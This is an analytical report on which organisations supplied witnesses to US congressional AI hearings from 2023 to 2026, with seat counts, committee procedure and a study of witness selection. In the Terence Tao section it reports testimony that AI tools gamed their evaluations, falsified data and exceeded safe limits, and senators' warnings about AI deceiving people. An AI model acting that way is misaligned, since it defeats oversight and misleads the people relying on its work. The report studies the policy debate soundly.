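| House Oversight subcommittee, 17 September 2025 | Consumer Technology Association; Samuel Hammond; Nicol Turner Lee, Brookings |
| House Judiciary subcommittee, 18 September 2025 | Thierer; Kevin Frazier, University of Texas; David Bray, Stimson Center |
| House Financial Services subcommittee, September 2025 | Turner Lee |
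| Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee, 2 December 2025 | Anthropic's Chhabra |
| House Energy and Commerce subcommittee, 17 December 2025 | Pannu; McKnight |
| House Science subcommittee, 14 January 2026 | Michael Kratsios, White House |

None of these 17 appearances is clearly safety-affiliated. Adding them to the main count would lower the safety share from 15% to 9% (four of 44). That figure is also rough, because witnesses left out of a press release could come from any group, and the majority party has little reason to feature the minority's witnesses in its releases.

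Witnesses at the Senate Commerce hearing on "winning the AI race" came from infrastructure, hardware and software companies, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A complete witness list would therefore mainly add to industry's total. POPVOX, a service that compiles congressional documents, dates the spring House Judiciary hearing to 2026, but the articles that members placed in its record suggest April 2025 or soon after.

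The hearing of 17 December 2025, "Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology", came closest to catastrophic risk. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) quotes two witnesses without giving their affiliations. Dr Pannu told members that Congress could require screening of orders for synthetic genes, and Mr McKnight described tools that analyse DNA in airport samples and detect signs of genetic engineering. Both discussed threats that could kill a great many people, but they specialised in biological danger from any source, so under the narrow rule they would probably count in the remainder or with national security.

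Anthropic's testimony in December 2025 supports counting company staff as industry witnesses. Chhabra (2025) argued on the company's behalf that China lagged significantly only in computing power, and that Chinese laboratories were using American models to train their own. A security official might have said the same, but Anthropic also competes with those laboratories.

*Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), the House Oversight Committee's listing for a hearing on 2 December 2026, names two subcommittees but no witnesses. The committee had last updated the listing on 24 November. The hearing was about how to respond to cyber incidents involving AI, which safety organisations, cybersecurity companies and government officials could all have addressed.

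### Ro Khanna's "virtual hearing"

On 23 September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna led a session on a US–China agreement to pace AI development and address shared risks such as loss of control. No other session in this period was so openly advertised as addressing the concerns of safety organisations. Fox Business called it a "House hearing" (Revell, 2026, *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*).

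Khanna's virtual hearing was almost certainly not a formal one. He is the ranking member of the select committee on China, and only its chair can call hearings. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Press Releases* (2026) said that Khanna would "convene a first-of-its-kind virtual hearing", whereas the same office had named the select committee itself as the host of a hearing on import controls a week earlier. The word "hearing" alone is weak evidence of formal status, because the office also announced a human rights event on 15 September as a "shadow hearing" and later called it just a "hearing".

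The count therefore excludes the session. Including it might not have raised the safety total, since the one witness Revell features, Miriam Vogel, heads EqualAI and spoke about companies' governance of AI.

House Democrats had faced the same limit in August. They could send OpenAI 23 written questions, but they could not get AI executives to testify under oath without the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson (Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*).

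Members of Congress also heard about catastrophic risk outside formal hearings. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). In April, a House subcommittee's roundtable on AI had taken "a turn toward the existential" as members aired their fears, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Min's office. The China committee held its hearing on the theft of American AI the same day, with no safety-affiliated witness.

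### Seats or hearings?

The choice of unit can change the result as much as the coding does, as the most recent hearings with known panels show. One of them, a House Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on frontier AI and "America's readiness for a major incident", had not yet taken place on 5 December. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists four witnesses for 10 December: the chief executive of Dragos, an executive of the security company Armadin, the director of a cybersecurity coalition and a fellow of AI Now. None is safety-affiliated, though a committee can change its list until the day of the hearing.

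| Hearing | Seats | Safety-affiliated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2026 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 1 December 2026 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 December 2026 (scheduled) | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| **All seats together** | **13** | **3** | **23%** |
| **Average of the three shares** | | | **20%** |
| **Hearings with any safety-affiliated witness** | | **1 of 3** | **33%** |

These three results, 23%, 20% and 33%, measure different things. The share of seats estimates how much of the testimony came from safety organisations. The average gives each hearing equal weight, so a hearing with five witnesses counts no more than one with four. The share of hearings shows how often members could question at least one witness from a safety organisation.

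If Hawley had invited only one of his three safety witnesses and given the other two seats to lawyers, safety witnesses' share of seats would have fallen to 8%, but the share of hearings with at least one safety witness would have stayed at 33%. If the three had instead testified at one hearing each, their share of seats would still have been 23%, but the share of hearings would have been 100%. Members at three hearings instead of one would then have heard from a safety organisation, with no change in the share of seats.

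Neither measure gives a usable rate. Leaving out the hearing that had not yet happened changes the results to three of nine seats and one of two hearings. Adding the 2 December hearing would make the share of hearings two in four if it had a safety-affiliated witness and one in four if it did not. The three hearings are also not a random sample, because they all fall within five months of the Hugging Face breach, when AI incidents were constantly in the news.

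The full tables have the same problem to a lesser degree. From the 118th Congress to the 119th, safety witnesses' share of seats rose about eightfold (from 2% to 15%), but the share of hearings with a safety witness rose only fourfold (from one in 14 to two in seven), because three of the new seats were at the same hearing.

### One fellow, four House hearings

A count of seats also doesn't show which witnesses testified more than once. Thierer testified before House committees on 8 April, 21 May and 5 June 2025, according to an article on the website of his employer, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He testified again at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 18 September, according to the official record, the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026). Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025) lists him as one of three Republican witnesses at that hearing, but places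 it in the week of 22 September.

The 2025 hearings covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, regulation in Europe and the American states, the government's own use of AI, and whether federal law should override state AI laws, but Thierer could make much the same argument at most of them. In April, one of the eight items on his agenda for competing with China was a moratorium on state AI rules or a federal law to override them. A moratorium was his main request in May, when Congress was considering a ten-year version. By September he was setting out several options for overriding state laws, including one that would override only rules for frontier models.

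Including his two appearances in 2024, Thierer testified at least six times in the two Congresses. The two tables list five safety-affiliated witnesses, each of whom appeared once. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since R Street publicised Thierer's appearances outside the sampled hearings and some safety witnesses may also have testified elsewhere. Still, no safety organisation in the sample had a witness with comparable experience. By his third or fourth hearing, a witness knows the format and committee staff know what he will say.

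Turner Lee was also a regular. Akin Gump records her at two House hearings in the same week of September 2025, and she had been the minority's witness opposite Thierer in March 2024. Dragos and AI Now each have a witness in the table and a different one on the list for 10 December. METR, Apollo Research and the AI Futures Project are on neither December list.

The Congressional Hearing Database's *Congressional Witnesses* lists 3,569 people and the number of times each has testified, but its index doesn't link them to particular hearings. For a fuller count of repeat appearances, a researcher would need to add those links to separate testimony on AI from testimony on other subjects.

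### Terence Tao on 1 December

None of the four witnesses at the 1 December 2026 hearing, "Innovation at Work: How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery", counts as representing a safety organisation. The House Science Committee's *Innovation at Work* (2026) lists the technical chief of a company that designs proteins with AI, the heads of Rhodium Scientific and A11yVets, and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. A coder who read only this list would expect favourable testimony about AI.

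Terence Tao told the subcommittee that AI agents had solved many long-standing open problems in mathematics, and he called the change in his field "nothing short of a new Industrial Revolution". But most of *Testimony of Dr. Terence Tao* (Tao, 2026) is a warning. He said AI tools had gamed the measures meant to judge them, pushed mathematical models beyond the range where they were safe to use, and falsified data to reach their assigned goals. He also said existing safeguards against human fraud and error might be "grossly inadequate" for a highly capable frontier model. He asked for many more people trained to "explain, audit, and control AI systems", and for the federal government to reduce risks through "strenuous testing and regulation" of new models. He also suggested that Congress re-establish the Office of Technology Assessment, its former in-house source of scientific advice.

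Staff at METR or Apollo Research, who study how models cheat on tests and whether people can still supervise them, could have said much of this. Tao came to it as a scientist whose field had just received a large number of AI-generated answers that it did not yet understand. That may make him more persuasive to members who distrust safety organisations, and harder to dismiss as an advocate.

He still doesn't count as a safety-affiliated witness, because his main work is mathematics. It is also unclear whether he would count under the rule that codes testimony for catastrophic risk, because his statement does not mention mass death or permanent loss of control. He would count only under a broader rule covering any testimony about unreliable or poorly controlled AI. Under that rule, safety witnesses would hold four of the 13 seats (31%) at the three autumn hearings instead of three, and would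 appear at two of the hearings instead of one.

At a hearing on AI and defence in spring 2025, witnesses warned that pursuing artificial general intelligence could cause tensions like those of the nuclear arms race, according to the National Law Review.

### The two Congresses compared

Since one hearing has such a large effect on the later figures, the comparison needs a column without it.

| | 118th Congress | 119th Congress | 119th without 30 September 2026 |
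|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 14 | 7 | 6 |
| Seats | 53 | 27 | 22 |
| Industry | 34% | 33% | 41% |
| Civil rights and consumer | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| National security | 11% | 15% | 18% |
| Safety-affiliated | 2% | 15% | 5% |
| Remainder | 47% | 30% | 27% |
| Hearings with a safety-affiliated witness | 1 (7%) | 2 (29%) | 1 (17%) |

Without Hawley's September hearing, Beall is the only safety witness in the 119th Congress, as Stuart Russell was in the 118th. The safety share then rises from 2% to 5% only because the sample is smaller. Industry's share is nearly the same in both Congresses when all hearings are counted. It rises when the September hearing is excluded, partly because no AI company was on that panel, Altman having declined an invitation.

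Party control does not explain the increase well. Leaving aside the Joint Economic Committee, which includes members of both chambers, Democratic-controlled committees, all in the Senate in the 118th Congress, gave safety-affiliated witnesses one of 31 sampled seats (3%). Republican-controlled committees, in the House in the 118th Congress and in both chambers in the 119th, gave them four of 45 (9%). Excluding 30 September, the Republican figure drops to one of 40, slightly below the Democratic one. The data do not support the idea that Democratic chairs were much more welcoming to safety organisations, though a sample with so few safety witnesses could easily miss a moderate difference.

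Two Republican chairs in the Senate took opposing positions on AI regulation, so a chair's party is a poor guide to their views. Ted Cruz opened the "winning the AI race" hearing in May 2025 by attacking the view of AI as "dangerous and opaque", and according to the IAPP, he treated even testing requirements as unnecessary or worse. Hawley used his hearing to call for new AI regulation, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). In the same month as Hawley's hearing, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

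Individual senators may matter more. Hawley had a leading role at both sampled Senate hearings with a safety-affiliated witness. He was the ranking member on Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee when Russell testified there in 2023, and he chaired the panel with Painter, Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo in 2026. Marsha Blackburn took over the Judiciary subcommittee, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026).

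The result is similar for the three committees that appear in both tables, House Science, Senate Commerce and Senate Homeland Security. They gave safety organisations none of their 16 seats in the 118th Congress and three in the 119th, all at Hawley's hearing. House Science gave them none in either Congress, whether the subject was risk management or scientific discovery. Senate Homeland Security had already shown an interest in dangerous technology in September 2023, when one of its subcommittees held a session, outside the sample, on threats to national security (Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023)).

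A hearing's title only partly indicated whether a safety witness would appear. In the later sample, three hearings had titles promoting the benefits of AI: "Less Hype, More Help", "AI and the American Dream" and "Innovation at Work". None of their 12 seats went to a safety-affiliated witness. Such titles seem to have been common, since the tracker lists six House Education and Workforce hearings whose titles began with "Building an AI-Ready America". But a title about danger didn't guarantee a safety witness. At "The AI Security Landscape", and on the witness list for "Not If, But When", "security" mostly meant protecting computer networks, and the committee chose people who work in that field. Beall, meanwhile, testified at a hearing subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead".

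## How committees choose their witnesses

Companies and researchers need a committee's invitation to testify before Congress. The committee's chair sets the hearing date and has the final say over the witnesses. The rules for choosing witnesses are public, but staff usually don't disclose the reasons for a particular choice, so most explanations of why a committee invited a given safety witness are inferences.

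### From staff memo to invitation

Senate staff typically start preparing for a hearing by writing a memo to the chair. According to a Congressional Research Service checklist (2009), they use the memo to argue for the hearing and state its intended result, which may be a bill or just the hearing itself. They also suggest witnesses and cover "political considerations". The majority's committee staff do some of the preparation, the two parties' staffs share some, and a senator's personal office may do the rest, so an aide there can influence the witness list without working for the committee.

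Staff then contact possible witnesses and often interview them. The Congressional Research Service notes that committees generally try to hear a range of views but may invite people from one side only. They can invite as many witnesses as they like. The chair then sends each one a formal letter giving the hearing's purpose, date and deadlines, and staff may meet the witnesses beforehand to go over procedure. The committee also decides the order in which witnesses speak, for instance to let one answer another.

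House chairs must announce a hearing at least a week ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). The committee can vote to waive the notice, or the chair and ranking member can agree to shorten it for good cause. A week gives an unfamiliar organisation little time to introduce itself, so groups that staff already know have an advantage.

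### The minority's witnesses

Both chambers give the minority party the right to call its own witnesses. In the House, a majority of the committee's minority members can ask the chair, before the hearing ends, for at least one day of testimony from people they select. The Senate has nearly the same rule, but it does not apply to the Appropriations Committee.

Members seldom use the House rule formally. The Congressional Research Service calls it a "backstop" and cites examples from 2004, 2005 and 2017. Congress wrote it into law in 1970 to protect committees' existing custom of honouring the minority's requests. If the minority invokes it, the chair still sets the date and decides whether the witnesses appear individually or as a panel, and the majority can schedule another day for its own witnesses.

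In practice the majority and minority negotiate, and the minority often gets one witness. Some House committees' rules treat the minority's right to call witnesses as satisfied once the chair has let it call at least one. The House Oversight hearing of March 2024 had three witnesses from free-market institutes and one, Nicol Turner Lee, for the minority. The Senate Banking hearing of June 2026 looks similar. Legis1 (2026) describes three of the witnesses there as broadly sympathetic to the administration's deregulation and Sarah Myers West of AI Now as the only critic.

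If a ranking member has only one seat to fill, choosing a safety researcher leaves no room for a union, a consumer group or a civil rights lawyer. That may be one reason safety organisations have done best when a chair wanted them. The Senate Finance Committee's rules, unusually, allow every member to choose witnesses, so a single interested senator could secure a seat for a safety witness without being chair or ranking member.

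### What House witnesses must disclose

The House "truth in testimony" rule now requires witnesses from outside government to disclose contracts with foreign governments and payments from them, as well as federal grants and contracts. The disclosures cover money that the witness or the organisation they represent received in the previous 36 months, if it relates to the subject of the hearing. Witnesses must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any organisation with an interest in that subject. Committees should post the disclosures 24 hours before the testimony where practicable, and no later than a day after it.

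Grants from private foundations are still not on the list, so the head of a safety group would have to declare the post but not the foundations that fund the group. The rule has had little bearing on the witnesses counted here, because only one of the five safety-affiliated witnesses, Mark Beall, testified in the House.

Expert witnesses with potential conflicts of interest also often disclosed far less than the rule required, according to Lytwynec, Sandoval and colleagues, reporting for the Investigative Reporting Workshop. Their reporting focused on scholars whose universities or think tanks take money from foreign governments. The finding matters more for think tanks than for safety organisations because think tanks supply a large share of the witnesses at AI hearings.

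### A study of 755,540 witnesses

The main statistical evidence on selection comes from *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by the political scientists Ban, Park and You. They collected records of 74,082 House, Senate and joint committee hearings from 1960 to 2018, with 755,540 witnesses. They matched each witness's affiliation to a list of about a million organisations and sorted the affiliations into 18 types. About 3% of witnesses had no recorded affiliation.

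Federal officials were the largest group, at 25% of all witnesses. Corporations made up 9%, think tanks and universities 8%, and non-profits of all kinds 7.5%. The total number of witnesses fell to about a fifth of its late-1970s peak, partly because Congress cut the number of subcommittees in 1995.

The researchers used about 31,000 legislative hearings in the House for their main tests. They compared the mix of witnesses at hearings with and without a bill attached, adjusting for the committee, the issue and the Congress. They made similar comparisons for divided government (when the president's party does not control the House) and for party control, adjusting for the president in office. The table gives the results, in percentage points, from their *Supporting Information for How Are Politicians Informed?* "None clear" means the estimate was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

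| Type of witness | Average share | Hearing considers a bill | Divided government | Democratic House majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal officials | 34.8% | −7.6 | −2.6 | None clear |
| Think tanks and universities | 9.3% | −1.9 | +2.2 | None clear |
| Corporations | 8.1% | −1.6 | None clear | None clear |
| Membership associations | 7.8% | +3.1 | None clear | None clear |
| Congress and its agencies | 7.7% | +6.2 | +1.0 | None clear |
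| Non-profits | 6.7% | +0.8 | None clear | None clear |
| Trade associations | 5.7% | +1.9 | None clear | −1.2 |
| Labour unions | 2.2% | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.3 |

Hearings on a bill also had about two more witnesses than other hearings, and a more varied mix. Ban and colleagues attribute this to what the chair wants at each stage. A chair who has not yet backed a bill is free to learn about the issue, and so invites officials and researchers. A chair with a bill to promote needs to find out who will support it and get that support on the record, and so favours unions and associations with many members.

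They argue that under divided government, a committee does not want to give the other party's president a platform, so it turns to think tanks, universities and Congress's own agencies for expertise. The drop in officials testifying was concentrated in subjects the president had emphasised in State of the Union speeches.

The idea that officials and researchers supply more analysis rests on a count of how often witnesses used 134 word stems associated with analysis. Officials and witnesses from think tanks or universities scored highest. Officials used about 32 more such words than ordinary citizens in an average testimony of 1,923 words. When two assistants judged a sample of 100 passages, their rankings correlated moderately with the word count, at 0.6. The stems include "risk", "test" and "standard", so a witness from an AI evaluation group would probably score well even with a weak argument.

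The last test concerned the loss of Congress's own expertise. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised committees on science. The House Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee had relied on it heavily. The share of their witnesses who came from think tanks and universities fell, relative to other committees, by 4.6 percentage points in the Congress of 1995–1996, by 1.7 in the next and by 3.7 in the one after. The average before the change was 7.3%. The researchers suggest that the two committees did not replace the lost advice with more outside experts because they no longer had enough staff to find and prepare them, since House leaders had cut committee staff at the same time. Only two committees were in the affected group, though, so something else particular to them could explain part of the drop.

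*Hearings on the Hill*, a 2024 book by the same three researchers (Ban, Park and You), makes broadly the same argument with slightly different totals (731,810 witnesses at 74,077 hearings from 1961 to 2018). The book adds that testimony becomes less analytical as a committee becomes more polarised. It also looks at House hearings on climate change, where officials, academics and think-tank staff cited the most research.

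### Predictions for AI hearings

Most of the 21 AI hearings in the two samples seem exploratory from their titles. Based on the study's findings, their witnesses would therefore include many officials, researchers and individual companies, but few unions.

Think tanks and universities filled ten of the 27 witness seats sampled in the 119th Congress (37%), compared with a historical average of 9%. Companies filled nine (33%), compared with 8%, and unions filled none. None of the 27 seats went to a serving federal official, although officials were the largest group in the historical data. Their absence raises the other groups' shares, but by far too little to explain the difference. Without officials, the historical share for think tanks and universities would still be only about 14%.

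The sample is part of the explanation, because it leaves out hearings whose full panel is not known, such as the one in January 2026 with Michael Kratsios of the White House. Committees also sometimes question officials at separate sessions. Still, Josh Hawley's panel on rogue AI in September 2026 included no officials, whereas all four witnesses at a Senate committee hearing on the new coronavirus in March 2020 were senior health officials. The chairman of that committee, Lamar Alexander, described their experience at length to explain why he had called them. At Hawley's hearing, two private non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, supplied the kind of technical judgement that government agencies had supplied on the virus.

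The prediction about divided government is harder to check. Government was divided in 2023 and 2024 and unified under the Republicans from 2025, so officials' share of witnesses should have risen. It did not rise in the sample, but the predicted effect of 2.6 percentage points is less than one seat in 27, which is far too small to detect.

The study has no category for safety organisations among its 18 types, so its predictions for them are also ambiguous. If METR counts as a research body, it should do better at exploratory hearings. If it counts as a non-profit, it should do slightly better once there is a bill. The researchers classified hearings partly by words such as "oversight" in their descriptions, so they would probably have excluded Richard Blumenthal's "Oversight of A.I." series from their legislative hearings even if their main tests had covered the Senate. The series is hard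 to classify in any case, because by September 2023 Blumenthal had a published framework for legislation and was telling witnesses that their insights would "enrich and expand" it.

According to the study, party control should make little difference, and the counts by party given earlier are consistent with that. In the House data, however, non-profits' share of seats was 1.6 percentage points higher at subcommittee hearings than at full committee hearings. Four of the five safety-affiliated witnesses testified to subcommittees, but this is little evidence of the same pattern because subcommittees held 15 of the 21 hearings.

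Panel size may matter more than any of this. The House hearings in the study averaged 9.8 witnesses, and the AI hearings averaged 3.8. The historical average includes decades when panels were larger, but small panels leave little room for a safety researcher, as the contrast with the Insight Forums suggested.

### Which committee is asking?

Congress has no standing committee for AI, so each committee approaches it through the subjects it already oversees. Ban and colleagues found that witness lists for hearings on all subjects also varied with the committee's work. Officials dominated the lists of the House Armed Services, Foreign Affairs and Veterans' Affairs committees, while businesses had a larger presence at Agriculture, Banking, Energy and Commerce, and Small Business.

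AI hearings follow the pattern loosely. Industry witnesses filled five of the eight seats at the two sampled Senate Commerce hearings. The House select committee on China gave three of its six seats to national-security witnesses. Its one safety-affiliated witness, Beall, had a defence background, as did Jason Matheny.

A determined chair can stretch a committee's jurisdiction a long way. Hawley was able to hold his hearing on AI agents in the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia and Census by presenting the subject as a national-security risk. The subcommittee is an unlikely place for AI policy, but it heard three of the five safety-affiliated witnesses in the two samples.

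In November 2026, as Senate Democrats debated how to regulate AI quickly in the next Congress, one senator proposed a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Such a committee would have to return to AI repeatedly and would find it hard to avoid questions about control and testing for long. Its chair's preferences would still affect which witnesses it invited. The China committee also has a single broad subject, and it invited a safety-affiliated witness to only one of its two sampled hearings.

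### Why these safety witnesses?

No public document explains why a committee chose any of the five safety-affiliated witnesses over someone else. Chairs' introductions come closest, but they show how a chair presented a witness to colleagues, not necessarily how the committee first came to consider that person.

The chair's interest is the best-supported explanation for the choice of witnesses. Blumenthal wanted to prepare legislation, and his introduction of Stuart Russell shows that his office knew about Russell's safety work. Roll Call reported that Hawley announced his bill on liability for AI agents the day before his hearing. The panel included a law professor who could discuss liability. Blumenthal used the same hearing to promote another Hawley bill, which would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI, and two of the witnesses ran organisations that do such testing. That is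 probably not a coincidence, although nobody has said who proposed them.

However, chairs who are interested in AI do not always invite witnesses from safety organisations. Russell was the only safety-affiliated witness in Blumenthal's series, whose other panels covered subjects such as journalism and election deepfakes.

Fame explains some invitations. Committees may use celebrity witnesses to attract press coverage, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Sam Altman is the obvious example. Fame probably also helped Yoshua Bengio get invited, and perhaps Russell. It doesn't explain well why committees chose Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who were little known to the public.

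Witnesses who have worked at a leading laboratory can describe it from the inside, which outside researchers cannot do. Blumenthal built a hearing around insiders such as William Saunders, who, like Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. With Altman absent, Hawley may have valued having a former employee of the company on the panel, but that is a guess.

First-hand knowledge of the Hugging Face breach is a weak explanation for the choice of witnesses. The breach made the hearing timely and influenced its subject, but none of the five witnesses worked for OpenAI or Hugging Face, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the breach, was not on the panel.

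### The dispute over congressional fellows

Some critics think the important choices happen earlier, when donors help decide who works in congressional offices. In October 2023 Politico reported that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and reducing catastrophic risk from AI is among its main concerns. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that, according to Politico, Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summed up the story as one of covert influence by a group tied to OpenAI and Anthropic.

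Senator Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow who had worked at OpenAI immediately before coming to Congress, according to Politico findings that Miguel (2023) relayed in the conservative magazine *The New American*. A senator's personal office can take part in planning a hearing, so the fellow could have suggested witnesses.

The published accounts do not mention this fellow, or any other, proposing a witness. The fellow worked in the office in October but may not have been there when it drew up the July panel. The office also didn't need specialist knowledge to think of Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, since all three had signed a widely reported statement on extinction two months earlier.

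Critics have objected to the arrangement regardless of whether it affects the choice of witnesses. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He said the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress to help write the laws. The Examiner also notes that Matheny, the most frequent national-security witness in the 2023 sample, once sat on Horizon's advisory board, though as president of RAND he did not need that connection to come to a committee's attention.

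Horizon argues that Congress lacks technical knowledge and that fellows supply it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes a programme that trains people with expertise in emerging technology and helps them find placements of one or two years. Most fellows have backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, notes that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. This answers the suspicion that fellows will soon return to industry, but not Stretton's objection, because a donor's influence would last longer if the people it funded stayed.

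The finding about the Office of Technology Assessment gives Horizon's argument some support. Committees that lost their in-house experts did not replace them with outside researchers, so an office with a technically trained fellow may well find better witnesses than one without. The finding also helps explain the critics' concern, because an office with few experts of its own depends more on the one a donor has provided.

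If the fellows served the AI companies, as critics complained, one would expect more industry witnesses. If they served their funder's concern with catastrophic risk, the critics' other complaint, one would expect more safety researchers. Safety organisations had one of 53 sampled seats in 2023 and 2024, when the programme was attracting this attention, so any effort by the programme to fill panels with safety witnesses failed. The fellows may have had more influence on bills and on senators' questions, which a count of witnesses would miss.

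### Declined invitations

Invitations most often become public when someone declines one. Elizabeth Warren, the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, invited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to the hearing of 11 June 2026. She wanted to ask about the chip maker's business in China, export controls and its donations to President Trump's inauguration. Huang declined, and Legis1 wrote that his refusal "spoke volumes". The refusal is weak evidence that he had something to hide, because an executive has ordinary reasons to avoid hours of hostile questions from a senator who cannot compel him to attend.

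Warren had difficulty because an invitation from the minority carries little force. Senate committees can subpoena a reluctant witness, but depending on the committee, this requires a majority vote, the agreement of the chair and ranking member, or sometimes only the chair's decision. A ranking member therefore cannot issue a subpoena without the other party's support. House Democrats had the same problem with OpenAI in August 2026.

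Although Hawley chaired the subcommittee, Altman declined to attend the hearing on Wednesday 30 September. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had received the invitation the previous Friday. Hawley did invite Altman, but five days was short notice for the head of a large company. It is not known whether Altman would have come with more time, or whether Hawley expected him to come. A witness's absence can help a senator who wants to show that a company is avoiding scrutiny. Hawley might also have struggled to get a subpoena if it required a vote, because most Republicans on his subcommittee were closer to the president's position on AI than to Hawley's.

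If Altman had agreed to join the other five witnesses, safety-affiliated witnesses would have held half of the seats instead of 60%, and much of the questioning would presumably have gone to him. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks, and a company with that much access loses little by declining to testify.

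## What members asked during and after the testimony

Witnesses influence Congress only if members take up what they say. The earliest sign of this is in members' questions, which can come months or years before a bill, but questions are easy to misread. A senator who asks a safety researcher about loss of control may have learnt about it from the researcher, a newspaper, or the aide who suggested inviting the researcher.

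### A test for uptake

A question counts as uptake if it uses a distinctive idea or term that a witness stated at a hearing on an earlier date and that the member had not used before. An idea or term is distinctive if the member is unlikely to have picked it up from general news coverage. The member may use it aloud, in a letter or in a question for the record.

The last condition rules out everything members say at the hearing, because staff often draft questions in advance from the written statements. Richard Blumenthal, for example, referred to witnesses' testimony in his opening remarks on 17 September 2024, before any of the four had spoken. According to Hendrix's transcript, he told one of them, apparently David Evan Harris, that his testimony had reassured the subcommittee that the horse was not yet out of the barn. He credited another witness with the remark that companies always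 favour regulation, "just not that regulation". He also mentioned a prediction that AI could match human intelligence within one to three years, the same range Helen Toner later gave when she spoke.

This shows some influence, since Blumenthal or his staff had evidently read the statements, but it may not have lasted beyond the hearing. A senator who repeats a witness's point may only be showing courtesy, or leading up to an answer he wants on the record. Senator Maria Cantwell also referred to a witness's testimony in July 2026, when she asked Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University about federal testing of AI. She told him that he had "brought this up" in his testimony, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

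It matters just as much whether the member had made a similar remark before. In September 2024 Blumenthal said that human-level AI was very far from science fiction and was "here and now". He had opened the July 2023 hearing with almost the same line, which the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) quotes. His 2024 remark is therefore weak evidence that he was echoing Toner's written statement, even though she complained minutes later that people treat the idea as science fiction.

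A member who first used an idea after a witness presented it may still have learned it elsewhere in between. If the member had used the idea before the hearing, the testimony didn't introduce it, though it may have made it seem more urgent. Comparing members' public statements before and after testimony also misses arguments that they absorb but never repeat in public.

### July 2023: elections, jobs and control

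At the hearing on 25 July 2023, Senator Blumenthal spoke directly about controlling AI. Near the top, his office's press release, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, quotes his warning to "beware of what it will do if we don't do something to control it". But the first subject it covers is election security, which he also asked about first.

Accounts of the hearing reflect what each writer was looking for. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, began as an attempt to collect a handful of quotations about existential risk, but there were so many that it became a partial transcript. The Center for AI Policy also selected quotations about global security risks, but noted that privacy, misinformation and jobs had come up too. Senator Josh Hawley asked about the role of large technology companies in smaller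 AI firms, the security of AI supply chains and the movement of AI jobs abroad, according to his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

These accounts are compatible. Catastrophic risk clearly came up often, but passages collected because they mention it cannot show how much of the session it took up.

The witnesses gave members at least two specific ideas to follow up, Stuart Russell's kill switch and Yoshua Bengio's research on defences against "rogue AIs", but the official record shows little sign that senators did so in writing. Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks, yet the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed volume lists prepared statements from Bengio and Russell and no written answers from either. Its one miscellaneous submission is a newspaper article, supplied by Hawley, about the toll of ChatGPT work on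 contract workers.

### September 2024: the insiders

In September 2024, Blumenthal raised loss of control only after a long list of harms that were already happening, including foreign interference in elections, faked sexual images of middle-school pupils and voice-cloning scams against older people. He then warned that AI as smart as people would be capable of "deceiving us, manipulating us, and concealing facts from us". He also said that the legislative framework he and Hawley had drafted included liability.

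Hawley spoke briefly, mostly about motives. He said executives had promised the subcommittee that AI would be wonderful for American workers, and that they always seemed to have a large financial interest in saying so. He valued the four witnesses because they had worked inside the companies and had less reason to paint a "rosy picture". Blumenthal mentioned China as a country using AI to interfere in American democracy. Neither senator argued in his opening that regulation would help China win an AI race, which became a common argument at the 2026 hearing.

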